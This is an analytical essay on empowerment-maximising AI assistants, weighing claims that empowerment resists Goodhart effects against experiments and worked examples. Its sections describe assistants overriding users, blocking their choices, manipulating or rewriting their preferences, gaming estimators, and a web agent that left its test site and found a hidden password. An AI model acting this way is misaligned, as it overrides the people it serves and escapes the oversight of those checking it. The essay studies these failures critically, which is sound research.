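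### Relearning the controls

Someone with a miswired panel would soon notice. They could press three of the four buttons and work out the fourth by elimination. They could then get whatever they wanted, so the zero chance in the table applies only to someone who keeps trusting the labels. Simple miswiring is only a minor problem if mistakes do little harm and the wiring stays the same.

Practice doesn't help with the encrypting box, because the result of one string gives no usable hint about any other. Finding a particular future would take about 1.7 × 10³⁸ attempts on average, or more than 10²¹ years at a billion attempts a second. And if the first string fixes the universe's future, the person gets only one attempt. Even the four-button panel is dangerous when a press can't be undone.

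The assistant also has no reason to make the controls learnable. Empowerment is defined as a maximum over every way of behaving, including ways that only someone who knew the wiring could plan. Suppose two panels change their wiring after every press, one at random and the other on a fixed schedule that only the assistant knows. The two look identical to the person. Yet empowerment is 0 bits on the first and 2 bits per press on the second, because randomness lowers empowerment but the person's ignorance of the schedule doesn't. Abel (2026), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, uses the term plasticity for how much an agent changes what it does in response to what it observes. A person needs plasticity to master an unfamiliar panel, but the assistant can maximise their empowerment without considering whether they have enough.

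Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan encountered a one-step version of this problem in 2022, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recount. Shuffling the keys of an interface doesn't change how much information a user's commands carry about what happens next. They added a second term to the objective that rewards an interface when the user's commands depend closely on the situation. They assume that people give noisier commands when an interface is confusing. The added term should work when confused people hesitate and experiment, but it would miss someone who confidently keeps pressing the wrong button.

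Designers could instead score how reliably the person can produce an outcome that someone names in advance. The box would then score almost zero, and a miswired panel would score well only after the person had learned how to use it. The lamps would still score higher than the working buttons if every pattern of light counted as an outcome, because anyone can set ten switches to match a requested pattern.

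### Choosing which states count

Designers can remove the lamps from the calculation by counting only some differences between states. When every detail counts, the switchboard in the first construction scores 9 bits and opening the goals scores 3.70. If designers count only which goal, if any, the person reaches, the switchboard scores 0 bits and opening the goals scores about 2.3. The assistant then opens the goals instead of choosing the switchboard, although only the measure has changed.

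Empowerment also depends on how finely outcomes are distinguished. If each of the ten lamps has four brightness levels and every level counts, the lamps give 20 bits instead of 10. If all that counts is whether any lamp is lit, they give 1 bit. To measure how much empowerment the lamps provide, someone must first decide which differences count, and that decision depends on what people care about and can't be derived from physics.

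This brings back some of the case-by-case design that Klyubin and colleagues wanted empowerment to replace. Choosing the relevant states is still easier than writing a utility function, because the designer has to list things that people might want but doesn't have to rank them or find out which one a particular person wants. For a household robot, the list might be short.

Mistakes in the list would still do harm. If the designer left out the lamps, and one person used them to signal to a neighbour, the assistant would have no reason to preserve that person's control of the lamps and would take it away whenever that raised the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes this kind of loss. Listing everything anyone might value would avoid such omissions, but it would also bring back the irrelevant details.

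Cannell proposes that the assistant use future states as its own learned world model represents them. The designer then doesn't have to list what counts, but the model's training determines it instead. A model trained to predict events will tend to keep whatever is useful for prediction. It may ignore individual dust particles, which would help, but it is likely to keep track of lamps. It would leave out the right things only if what is worth predicting happened to match what people care about, or if it learned about people's values from the training data.

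Even a perfect list wouldn't fix the miswired buttons, because all four of their outcomes belong on it and the score is still 2 bits. The assistant would also have to know which outcome a person means when they press a given button. Identifying the right wiring among the 24 possibilities takes about 4.6 bits, more than twice the panel's score. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* claims that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. But to avoid both the lamps and the miswiring, an assistant would have to know what people might want and how they try to get it. Empowerment would spare it only from finding out which of those things a particular person wants.

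## Would an empowering assistant let people use their options?

An assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to oppose the choices that make options worth having, even if it knows what a person might want and how they try to get it. This is because pursuing one goal usually closes off others. Someone who buys a house has less money for everything else, and in the hub example a person loses 2 bits of empowerment by taking any exit. Researchers have seen this conflict in simple games, although they have also built assistants that help.

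### Hovering instead of landing

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for Assistance via Empowerment), tested an empowering assistant on real people, which they believe nobody had done successfully before. Their assistant learns by trial and error from a reward with two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

R_original covers whatever the designers already know the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions. The second part estimates the person's empowerment, and c sets how much that estimate counts.

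The first experiment simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but wasn't told where the person was heading. A rival assistant estimated the destination from the person's moves. When the person started in the middle of the grid and the rival had only two candidate destinations, one of them correct, the person always got there, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true destination was missing from the candidates, the person got there only 55 per cent of the time, because the rival sometimes pushed a block onto it. With the empowering assistant, the person always arrived but took 4.8 steps.

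Du and colleagues tested empowerment with human players in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. A co-pilot program sees the craft's motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the flags, and it can override commands it rates as poor. Calculating empowerment takes too long for a live game, so the researchers used a rough substitute. They simulated ten random flights from the current state and measured how widely the end points varied.

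Twenty people played 50 rounds with a co-pilot that had learned from landings alone and 50 with one whose reward also included the empowerment term. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of rounds with the first and 33 per cent with the second. They said the empowering co-pilot made the game easier. They also rated their control over the craft higher with it, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

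People want more from a co-pilot than a high landing rate. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed 14 per cent of the time alone and 68 per cent with a different kind of co-pilot. But they preferred a version that intervened more selectively, and rated it better for ease, control and autonomy.

The gains in Du and colleagues' study came with c set to 0.001, which had worked best among values from 0.00001 to 10 in tests with simulated pilots. Larger values made the co-pilot focus on keeping the craft stable, and when c was too large, it tended to override the player and hover. A craft can reach many more places from mid-air than from the ground, so landing lowered its empowerment score even though the goal of the game was to land.

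This is limited evidence against immunity to Goodhart's law. The score measured the spread of random flights, not empowerment itself, and Du and colleagues mention the hovering as an observation, without figures. Raising c also changes the objective, whereas a Goodhart effect in the strict sense comes from pursuing the same objective harder. The favourable result is limited too, because both co-pilots received a reward for landing at the right site. The study therefore tested empowerment as a supplement to a task reward, not as an assistant's whole purpose.

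In a comment in *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, Zhao, who had considered researching human empowerment, cited the hovering as a reason to doubt Cannell's proposal. Cannell replied that nearly every machine-learning system fails with some settings, and that the game is far too short for empowerment and the player's goal to converge. He imagined a craft with limited fuel and a crew who would die in a crash but could continue their mission for years after a safe landing. Landing would then be the most empowering plan.

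Arguing that the outcome depends on the settings concedes that empowerment is not immune to Goodhart's law. Du and colleagues found a good value of c, the weight on empowerment, by counting successful landings, so they had to measure the true objective to know how much empowerment was too much. Zhao similarly objected that a quantity is not safe to maximise if giving it too much weight does harm.

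Cannell's point about the length of the game is better, because limited fuel would reverse the result. Hovering until the tank is empty leads to 0 bits of empowerment forever, while landing leads to years of activity. But this reversal depends on what happens after the landing as well as on how far ahead the co-pilot looks. If fuel were unlimited and the crew wanted to settle permanently on a plain with nothing to do, a longer horizon would make landing look worse. Cannell's reply works only for goals that lead to more options than they use up, and people have other goals too.

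### Blocking the corridor

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, directly tested the effect of looking further ahead. This is the tunnel prototype that Cannell cites. An assistant shares a small grid with a leader, a simulated agent that has already learned to get an apple. The assistant can see whether the apple is still there, but has no information that the leader wants it. It scores each situation by how many states the leader could reach within n steps, or by how unpredictable the leader's position will be after n steps. Both scores use the leader's actual behaviour, and in a world without chance the unpredictability score equals effective empowerment.

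In one version of the grid, a door separates the leader from the apple, and the assistant can hold the door open by standing on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7 for the assistant's later scores. With the higher discount factor and a long horizon, the assistant opened the door and kept clear of the corridor. With the same discount factor and a short horizon, it stood in the corridor's entrance and the leader never got the apple. Each combination gave the same result in all ten runs.

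A high discount factor on its own therefore didn't help. It makes an assistant with a short horizon give weight to many future scores, but each score counts only the places the leader can reach in a few steps. Few places are within reach from inside a corridor, so being there scores badly. A horizon of twelve steps is effectively unlimited in this small grid, and it is long enough for the leader to walk into the corridor and out again.

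The longer horizon probably helped because the corridor wasn't a trap. If a gate had shut permanently behind the leader, an assistant that looked further ahead would have had more reason to block the way, since the leader's options would never have recovered. (Du and colleagues' method, which Franzmeyer and colleagues ran for comparison, blocked the corridor at every horizon from 3 to 12 steps.)

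Franzmeyer and colleagues also found good evidence that such assistants can be useful. In a game where two agents must surround an apple to collect it, an assistant that maximised the leader's choices brought the leader about as much reward as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the leader's choices were better at keeping it from being caught than assistants that received its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that learning was easier because the measure of choice gave frequent feedback, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

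In a third test, the assistant distributed three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34 per cent of the time when the assistant distributed resources at random, and 7 to 8 per cent when it maximised their choices. An assistant that knew their preferences did no better than the one that maximised their choices.

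In these tasks, unlike in the corridor, the leader's goal rarely conflicts with its range of choices. A leader that eats an apple in the open, escapes a pursuer or receives a resource keeps most of its options.

### Counting the assistant's own interference

Whether an assistant obstructs people also depends on how it calculates their empowerment. Suppose a person can spend each day in any of four towns or enter a monastery for good, and they plan to enter the monastery tomorrow. Every day in the monastery is the same, so their empowerment there is 0 bits. Until they enter, they have five possible outcomes, so their empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

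The assistant could leave them free, bar them from the monastery, or keep them in one town. Its score for each policy depends on whether the calculation includes what the assistant itself will do:

| What the assistant does | Daily score if its interference is ignored | Daily score if its interference counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person free | 2.32 bits, then 0 once they enter | 2.32 bits, then 0 once they enter |
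| Bars the monastery | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| Keeps the person in one town | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |

An assistant that ignores its own interference when it measures a person's freedom can stop them from using any of their options and still give itself a full score. Du and colleagues' co-pilot had this defect. They calculated empowerment from simulated flights in which random commands moved the craft, so the co-pilot could have ignored every command from the player without lowering its score on the empowerment term.

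Counting the assistant's interference makes captivity worthless, but the assistant would still bar the person from the monastery. Doing so gives up a third of a bit each day but prevents the loss of all the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9, barring the monastery is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits in total, while leaving the person free is worth 2.32.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant did account for its own interference. It calculated where the leader could go if the assistant itself stayed still, so standing at the corridor's entrance removed the corridor from the leader's reachable states. The researchers also excluded the variety of the assistant's own movements from the score, because otherwise the assistant could have raised it by wandering about. The assistant still blocked the corridor when the horizon was short, presumably because losing those few states lowered the score less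 than letting the leader go where it had little choice.

The assistant bars the monastery because it recalculates the person's empowerment every day, including the days after they have chosen. If it instead calculated their empowerment once, at the start, over every course their life could take, it would gain nothing by barring the monastery. The person could still do everything with the monastery open that they could do with it barred, by not entering. Channel capacity is a maximum over ways of behaving, so an extra option can never lower it.

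This is a real defence of empowerment, and it covers irreversible choices as well as reversible ones. It requires the assistant to keep to its original calculation even after the person has used up their options. Neither experiment worked this way, nor does Cannell's limit formula, which adds up the person's power at every step. Nobody can calculate channel capacity over a whole life, and a single calculation at the start would still count control over irrelevant lamps. But an assistant that kept to its original calculation would have no incentive to stop people from choosing.

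### No good time to spend

Two of Cannell's readers, Charlie Steiner and Steven Byrnes, objected that an empowering AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Suppose a person could do 8 things with their savings, and both the savings and the number of options double every period. Their empowerment is 3 bits now and t + 3 bits after t periods. Spending the money reduces it to 0. Waiting one more period always adds a bit, so the assistant never favours spending.

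Now suppose the enjoyment that the person gets from spending equals the number of bits they had just before. If they discount each period by β, spending at period t is worth βᵗ(t + 3) to them today:

| Person's discount factor | Best period to spend | Value of spending then | Value of never spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 96 | 37.7 | 0 |

As β approaches 1, the best date moves later without limit, so the person's best plan looks more and more like the assistant's, as Cannell's argument predicts. But the two plans can agree for 96 periods and still differ in the one that matters, and the person's loss from following the assistant's plan grows tenfold between the first row and the last.

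Cannell suggests that designers could match the assistant's discount factor to the person's. The assistant would then trade some of the person's long-term options for short-term ones, but spending scores nothing at any discount factor, so the last column of the table wouldn't change.

Designers could also set a date after which nothing counts. Zhao doubts that anyone can choose it well, because a date that is too early makes the assistant short-sighted and one that is too late makes it hoard. Cannell replies that death already limits how far ahead it makes sense to save. But he also expects people to move into computers, which would remove this limit in the distant future, where he thinks empowerment works best.

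His best reply is that much spending converts one kind of option into another. Dinner with friends costs money but strengthens friendships, and a tourist who pays for a submarine trip comes back with knowledge and a good story. An assistant that counted all these gains would approve of a lot of spending, so the reply preserves the immunity claim for any purchase that creates more options than it uses up.

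However, the assistant would approve for the wrong reasons, and this affects which purchases it would favour. If dinner with an influential stranger adds 0.3 bits of empowerment and dinner with an old friend adds 0.1, the assistant favours the stranger. Some spending buys no empowerment, as Cannell accepts for an expensive meal alone at home. He expects such cases to matter less once people can have any pleasure at any time for free, but until then they are exceptions to the claim.

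### Commitments that people value

Some choices are valuable partly because they close off alternatives. Zhao mentions environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. If an assistant gave a protester a hidden way to untie the rope, the protester would gain an option, but the protest would be less effective. A vow or a promise can work the same way.

Having children, an example from Myers and colleagues, is a commitment that far more people make. Parents lose time, money and freedom of movement for years. Cannell can reply that they trade these for other forms of influence, and *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that children can help their parents live longer. But the post accepts that an AI that empowered only a few particular people might try to end reproduction. Cannell expects this tendency to weaken if the AI empowers humanity more broadly. He has said that the values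 that depart from empowerment are almost all related to sex. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls this an overstatement because people also want to raise children.

The reader JenniferRM raised the case of someone who spends 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, then decides that this existence is not for them and wants to die. Cannell predicted that an AI maximising only this person's empowerment would never want them to give up, although they might by then be too powerful for its wishes to matter.

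He defends the AI's attitude with the story of Bob, a contented man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray damages his brain. Before the damage, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and afterward he would probably accept a cure. The story gives a good reason to help a person whose wish to die comes from illness or suffering. It doesn't settle JenniferRM's case, in which nothing has gone wrong with the person's brain and their earlier self might have wanted to keep the right to leave.

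JenniferRM answered that if people have to overpower an AI, or bargain with it, to get something they might validly want, the design needs corrigibility after all. Cannell replied that they wouldn't have to bargain, because such an AI would try to give people more power, including power over itself. That would be true of an assistant that calculated empowerment once at the start, but one that scored the person's empowerment every day would grant any power except the power to end the scoring.

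Cannell's remedy of learning short-term preferences would allow the meal at home, but raising children, keeping a vow and refusing further life are long-term decisions. To respect them, the assistant would have to let learned values override empowerment in the long term too. That might well produce a better assistant, but it would mean giving up the claim of immunity to Goodhart's law, since the person would then depend on the assistant having learned their deepest values correctly.

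### Changing what the person wants

An assistant can avoid obstructing anyone if people stop wanting to use their options. Steiner argued that an empowering AI would oppose people pursuing their goals, because doing so would use up their power, and would prefer to persuade or alter them to want power for its own sake.

Cannell answered that the AI has no incentive to change a person's long-term values. He is right about any single moment. Empowerment depends on what a person could do, so on the day before entry it is 2.32 bits whether the person wants to enter the monastery or dreads it. But what the person wants affects where they will be the day after. If the assistant leaves the monastery open and talks the person out of entering, it scores 2.32 bits every day, or about 23.2 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Barring the monastery scores only 20, because it removes an option that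 persuasion leaves open, even though the person will never use it.

Counting the assistant's interference doesn't help, because persuasion changes what people do without changing what their actions would cause. Calculating only once, at the start, would remove the motive to persuade people, as it removed the motive to bar the monastery. But effective empowerment gives an assistant a further reason to influence people, since someone with fixed habits scores lower than someone who varies what they do.

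Byrnes compared two cases. In the first, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday onwards they gather more resources themselves. He couldn't see how the empowerment formula would score the first case well and the second badly. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could create wealth for them more effectively by itself, so it would gain little from brainwashing them.

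That is a reasonable answer if the brainwashing is meant to make people more productive, but not if it is meant to stop them from spending. However efficiently an AI makes someone rich, their empowerment still falls when they give the money away, and it falls further when they have more to give. A strict maximiser would act on even a small gain, and *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* suggests that influencing people with "clever words" would be an easy early way to empower them. The post also predicts that an AI would eventually want to change parts of people's minds. It argues that instrumental convergence would probably make these changes good for them in the long run, but this assumes the convergence that is in dispute.

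Cannell also relies on preserving identity as a protection, because the AI must keep empowering the same person. Steiner replied that a maximiser would treat this as a constraint and look for the most powerful being that still passed as that person. How much of someone's character survived would then depend on how strict the identity test was. Byrnes worried most about the values that depart from empowerment, because he thinks they determine whether the distant future is worth having. Cannell expects those values to drift anyway and warns against fixing them in place by mistake.

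He conceded that an empowering AI may have an incentive to change a person's discount factor to match its own, which he considered a minor change. In the savings example, that change would defeat the person's original plans. Someone whose discount factor rises from 0.85 to 0.99 delays spending from period 3 to period 96. At their original discount factor, the money would then be worth less than 0.0001 units to them, instead of 3.7.

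## What goes wrong when empowerment has to be estimated?

Nobody can calculate a person's empowerment exactly outside toy worlds. A person who chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible action sequences, and an exact calculation requires the probability of every outcome for each sequence. Practical systems therefore maximise an estimate. The estimate is a proxy for empowerment, which is itself a proxy for what the person wants, so maximising the estimate can cause additional Goodhart effects.

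### Trying actions at random

The simplest estimators simulate random behaviour and measure how widely the results vary, as Du and colleagues' co-pilot did. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, give a more detailed version for a robot that has to reach a target without hitting anything. They first needed a new definition. In a continuous world without chance, the slightest change in steering leads to a slightly different position, so a robot can reach infinitely many distinguishable places and its empowerment is infinite everywhere. They use the logarithm of the volume of space that the robot can safely reach instead, and estimate it in four steps:

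1. The program draws many random control sequences and simulates where each would take the robot from its current position and speed.
2. It separates the end points of safe runs from those of runs that hit an obstacle.
3. It draws the smallest shape without dents around the reachable points, then subtracts the regions where crashed runs cluster.
4. The logarithm of the remaining volume is the estimate.

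Adding an empowerment term made a simulated drone safer. Daubt and Redder multiplied the drone's reward for nearing the target by the logarithm of c times the safe volume, so a smaller c requires more free space. Over 100 obstacle layouts, the drone succeeded 82 per cent of the time without the empowerment term, 89 per cent with c at 10, 92 per cent with c at 1, and 99 per cent with c at 0.5. At 0.5, it took 7.6 seconds to clear the obstacle instead of 6.6. The drone was protecting its own empowerment, though, and it also had a reward for reaching the target. Lowering c also changes the objective, as raising the weight on empowerment did in Du and colleagues' study.

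Random trials give poor estimates of empowerment at long horizons. If the way out of a maze takes ten correct moves, with four directions to choose from at each, about one random run in a million finds it, while a person who knows the maze gets out every time. Daubt and Redder set the horizon to the time the robot needs to stop from full speed, because over a much longer horizon every random run may crash. Cannell expects empowerment and people's goals to converge at long horizons, which is where this estimator is least accurate.

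Varied results also don't prove influence when chance plays a part. If a panel has two buttons and each reliably lights its own lamp, the person using it has 1 bit of empowerment. If an assistant then rewires the panel so that either button lights one of four lamps at random, random pressing lights four different lamps instead of two, but the person's empowerment falls to zero.

### Guessing the action from its result

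A second approach asks how well somebody could work out the action by looking at what happened afterwards. A program called a decoder learns to assign a probability q(a | s) to each action a after seeing the result s. However good or bad the decoder is,

$$I(A;S)\;\ge\;H(A)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s)\big]$$

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the result, and the second term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the action actually taken. Researchers call the sum of these terms a variational lower bound. To estimate channel capacity, they also adjust how actions are chosen to maximize the bound. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende used such a bound in 2015 as a reward for agents exploring on their own.

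With four reliable buttons pressed equally often, H(A) is 2 bits. The estimate is also 2 bits if the decoder always assigns the right button a probability of 1. It falls to 2 + log₂ 0.7, or about 1.49 bits, if that probability is always 0.7, and to zero if the decoder has learned nothing and assigns each button 0.25.

This estimator never overstates empowerment on average, which is an advantage over measuring spread, but it can still rank situations wrongly. For example, a second panel might have eight reliable buttons whose effects are hard to tell apart, so the decoder gives the button that was pressed a probability of only 0.25. The estimate is then 3 − 2 = 1 bit, although the person has 3 bits. An assistant using this estimate would choose the four-button panel, because the decoder identifies its buttons more accurately. More generally, it would favour kinds of influence that are easy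 to recognise.

The guarantee also requires knowing H(A), which measures how unpredictable the actions are. An agent that chooses its own actions can calculate H(A), but an assistant has to estimate it for a person. If the assistant overestimates H(A) by 1 bit, its empowerment estimate rises by 1 bit and may exceed the person's real influence.

### Matching actions with futures

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces a third method, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It estimates effective empowerment, so it needs only records of what the person did and what followed. Neural networks learn three representations, each a list of numbers:

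- φ(s, b, a) represents the current state s together with the assistant's action b and the person's action a.
- φ′(s, b) represents the same moment without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how well a moment and a later state fit together. The networks learn from a matching game. The program takes N moments from the records, each paired with a later state that really followed it, and adjusts the lists to maximise

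$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^{\top}y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{x_i^{\top}y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i^{\top}y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{x_j^{\top}y_i}}\right]$$

Here x is φ or φ′ and y is ψ. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right future out of N candidates for a given moment. If there are two candidates, and the right one scores 2 and the wrong one 0, this probability is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The second fraction is the probability of picking the right moment for a given future. The program does this matching once with the person's action included and once without it.

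If knowing the person's action makes the matching easier, the action must have influenced the future. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores:

$$r=\big(\phi(s,b,a)-\phi'(s,b)\big)^{\top}\psi(s^{+})\;\approx\;\log\frac{P(s^{+}\mid s,b,a)}{P(s^{+}\mid s,b)}+\text{constant}$$

On the panel with four reliable buttons, the first lamp lights with probability 1 if we know the person pressed the first button, and with probability 1/4 if we don't know which button they pressed. The reward is log 4, which is about 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. If the lamps light at random, both probabilities are 1/4 and the reward is zero. ESR alternates between improving the representations and training the assistant by trial and error to increase this reward.

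Myers and colleagues point out that the constant doesn't affect which policy is best, which is true if the offset is the same everywhere and every episode lasts equally long. If the assistant can influence when an episode ends, an offset of 0.1 per step would reward it for prolonging the episode. The offset may also vary. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use a similar estimator in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* and note that imperfect training can leave errors that depend on the situation and the action. Their matching game runs in only one direction, while ESR's runs in both, which in theory leaves a single constant, but only once training has reached a perfect solution.

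### The ceiling at log N

A matching game among N candidates can reveal only so much. Researchers usually turn the result into an estimate of mutual information by averaging

$$\log_2\frac{N\,e^{x_i^{\top}y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{x_i^{\top}y_j}}$$

The true future is one of the N candidates in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed N and the estimate can't exceed log₂ N bits. With 256 candidates, the ceiling is 8 bits. A person who controls ten switches has 10 bits of empowerment, and one who controls a thousand has 1,000, but even a perfectly trained estimator would estimate about 7.8 bits for the first and 8 for the second. An assistant relying on it could take away 990 of the thousand switches, and the estimate would fall by only about a quarter of a bit. The more empowered someone already is, the less the estimate reflects changes in their empowerment.

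ESR's reward avoids this ceiling because it uses the scores directly instead of the average above. But training hardly adjusts a score once the correct future scores highest in nearly every comparison. The very high scores, which a maximiser seeks most, are therefore among the least constrained by the data. The difference between two lower bounds also isn't necessarily a lower bound. Song and colleagues sometimes get negative estimates, although mutual information can't be negative.

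### Why harder search finds the errors

An optimiser that ranks plans by their estimated empowerment favours plans whose estimates are too high. If every available plan would leave a person with 5 bits of empowerment, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the highest estimate among ten plans will average about 6.5 bits. That average rises to about 8.2 bits for a thousand plans and about 9.9 for a million, nearly double the 5 bits the person would actually have.

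That example is harmless because all the plans are equally good. Extremal Goodhart effects are more dangerous. Learned estimators tend to make their largest errors in situations unlike their training data. If some of those situations leave the person with little influence, searching hard for plans with high estimated empowerment can make the person worse off.

Checking the estimate for the chosen plan isn't enough to rule this out. A theorem in a working draft by Richard Csaky gives the right test. In Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, both the proxy and the true objective run from 0 to 1, and the question is how much of the true objective is lost by picking the option with the best proxy score. The loss is at most the range of the gap between the two across all options. Two plans are enough to illustrate it:

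| | True value | Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The optimiser picks Plan B, whose estimate is exactly right, and loses 0.3 because it underrated Plan A. The gaps range from −0.4 to 0, so by the theorem the loss can be at most 0.4. An error that is the same for every plan has a range of zero, so a true constant in ESR's reward wouldn't matter. A more capable assistant considers more plans, which can widen the range but never narrow it.

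ESR is partly protected against overestimates because it keeps collecting records of what happens under the assistant's latest policy, so a falsely high score should come down after the assistant has acted on it. Myers and colleagues list this reliance on trial and error as a limitation. Trial and error can correct an overestimate in a game that restarts, but the correction would come too late if the assistant's first attempt did permanent damage.

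### Worse than random

Myers and colleagues tested ESR in two simulated settings, the first of which was Du and colleagues' grid of movable blocks. With two blocks, the person eventually earned similar rewards with ESR and with AvE, Du and colleagues' random-rollout method, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

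The second setting was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The assistant carries ingredients and dishes around a kitchen for a simulated cook trained by imitation. A further rival, reward inference, tries to work out from the cook's behaviour what earns a reward. Average rewards in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
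| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In the Cramped Room, the cook earned more than 13 times as much with a random assistant as with AvE, so optimising a poor estimate did far worse than not optimising at all. We can't tell from the rewards alone whether AvE raised its estimate in ways that hurt the cook or failed to learn anything useful. Reward inference also did worse than random in this kitchen, so inferring goals badly can do harm too.

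ESR beat the random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent, without any information about what earned a reward. In one recorded game it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues attribute this to its objective, which favours giving the cook's own actions more effect on what happens. These results are encouraging, but the cooks were simulated, and the recipes gave ESR little opportunity to gain control over things that didn't matter.

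### Mirrors, echoes and error messages

An estimate also depends on where the assistant looks for the effects of a person's actions. If it looks at what the person senses, the feedback from a mirror raises the score. Cannell suspects this feedback is why people find mirrors so fascinating, particularly in virtual reality. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* warns that in a text-based world, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would give almost the highest possible score.

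Csaky describes a camera that classifies its own display and never looks at the object it was meant to examine.

Cannell proposes measuring influence over the state of the world instead, but the AI still has to infer that state from its observations. Myers and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in ESR, which assumes that the person and the assistant have the same information about the world. An assistant that can restrict what it observes might raise its reward by doing so, without helping anyone.

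Song and colleagues found something close to the echo when they tested language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. They estimated how much the agents' actions influenced later observations. In a simulated airline's customer service, both the estimate and task success rose with model size, with the estimate going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. In a simulated shop, the estimate fell as model size increased, because the smaller models invented many invalid commands. These produced many different error messages, which the estimator counted as influence. All three models completed only 3 to 7 per cent of the shop's tasks.

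A web-browsing test gave a different kind of misleading score. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly at tasks on a copy of the forum site Reddit, yet its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of two more successful models. In 40 per cent of its runs, it had left the copy for real websites. Its influence over which pages it saw was irrelevant to the tasks, but it was real, so a more accurate estimator wouldn't have lowered the score.

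In small text games, where true empowerment could be computed, the estimates tracked it well, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In three of the four web domains, the estimates' rank correlation with task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, but it was only 0.39 when Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and domain. They also hid the password to a shop's administration page, and an agent running on GPT-4o found it and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits for correct login entries and −0.094 bits for incorrect ones. An overseer might use such jumps to notice when an AI system gains new access.

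However, none of these agents was trying to raise its score. An agent rewarded for this estimate could learn to send invalid commands on purpose. Song and colleagues warn that optimising empowerment could encourage agents to game the metric, and recommend using it alongside measures of task success.

### Options nobody could work out

In Cannell's cryptocurrency example, channel capacity counts a string as an option even though nobody could work it out. He hopes that approximations will reduce this problem. They do to some extent, but they also leave out options that people really have.

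Suppose a person at a keyboard with 27 keys might type an unknown password, type the word "yes", or use an emergency command that they have never needed. A random run of three keystrokes produces "yes" about once in 20,000 attempts, so ten runs will almost certainly miss it. ESR learns from the person's actual behaviour, which includes "yes" but not the emergency command:

| | Unknown password | The word "yes" | Unused emergency command |
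|---|---|---|---|
| Exact channel capacity | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Ten random runs | Almost certainly missed | Almost certainly missed | Almost certainly missed |
| ESR | Missed | Counts | Missed |

None of the three assigns value the way we would want. An assistant using ESR would have no reason to preserve the emergency command, and one using exact capacity would treat the password as valuable.

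*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) narrows the list by giving each action a cost and counting only sequences that fit within the agent's budget. This would exclude a journey that someone can't afford. The password would stay on the list, because typing the right characters uses no more of the budget than typing the wrong ones, even though the person lacks the computation needed to find the right ones.

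The estimator also has to identify which events are the person's choices. Tsiokos simulated a system driven by an outside schedule. Treating the schedule as the agent's choice produced an estimate of 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct model gave zero. An assistant could make the same mistake about someone whose heating runs on a timer they can't change. Cannell mentions the reverse case, in which somebody unplugs the wire that carries an AI's output. The AI's model must then reflect that the signals the AI still produces no longer affect anything.

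### Would any capable AI solve these problems?

Cannell responds that powerful AI systems must overcome such difficulties whether they are selfish or altruistic. He agrees that some approximations would break the convergence between empowerment and people's goals. But he thinks these approximations would handicap a selfish AI just as much as a helpful one, and that designers are unlikely to use them.

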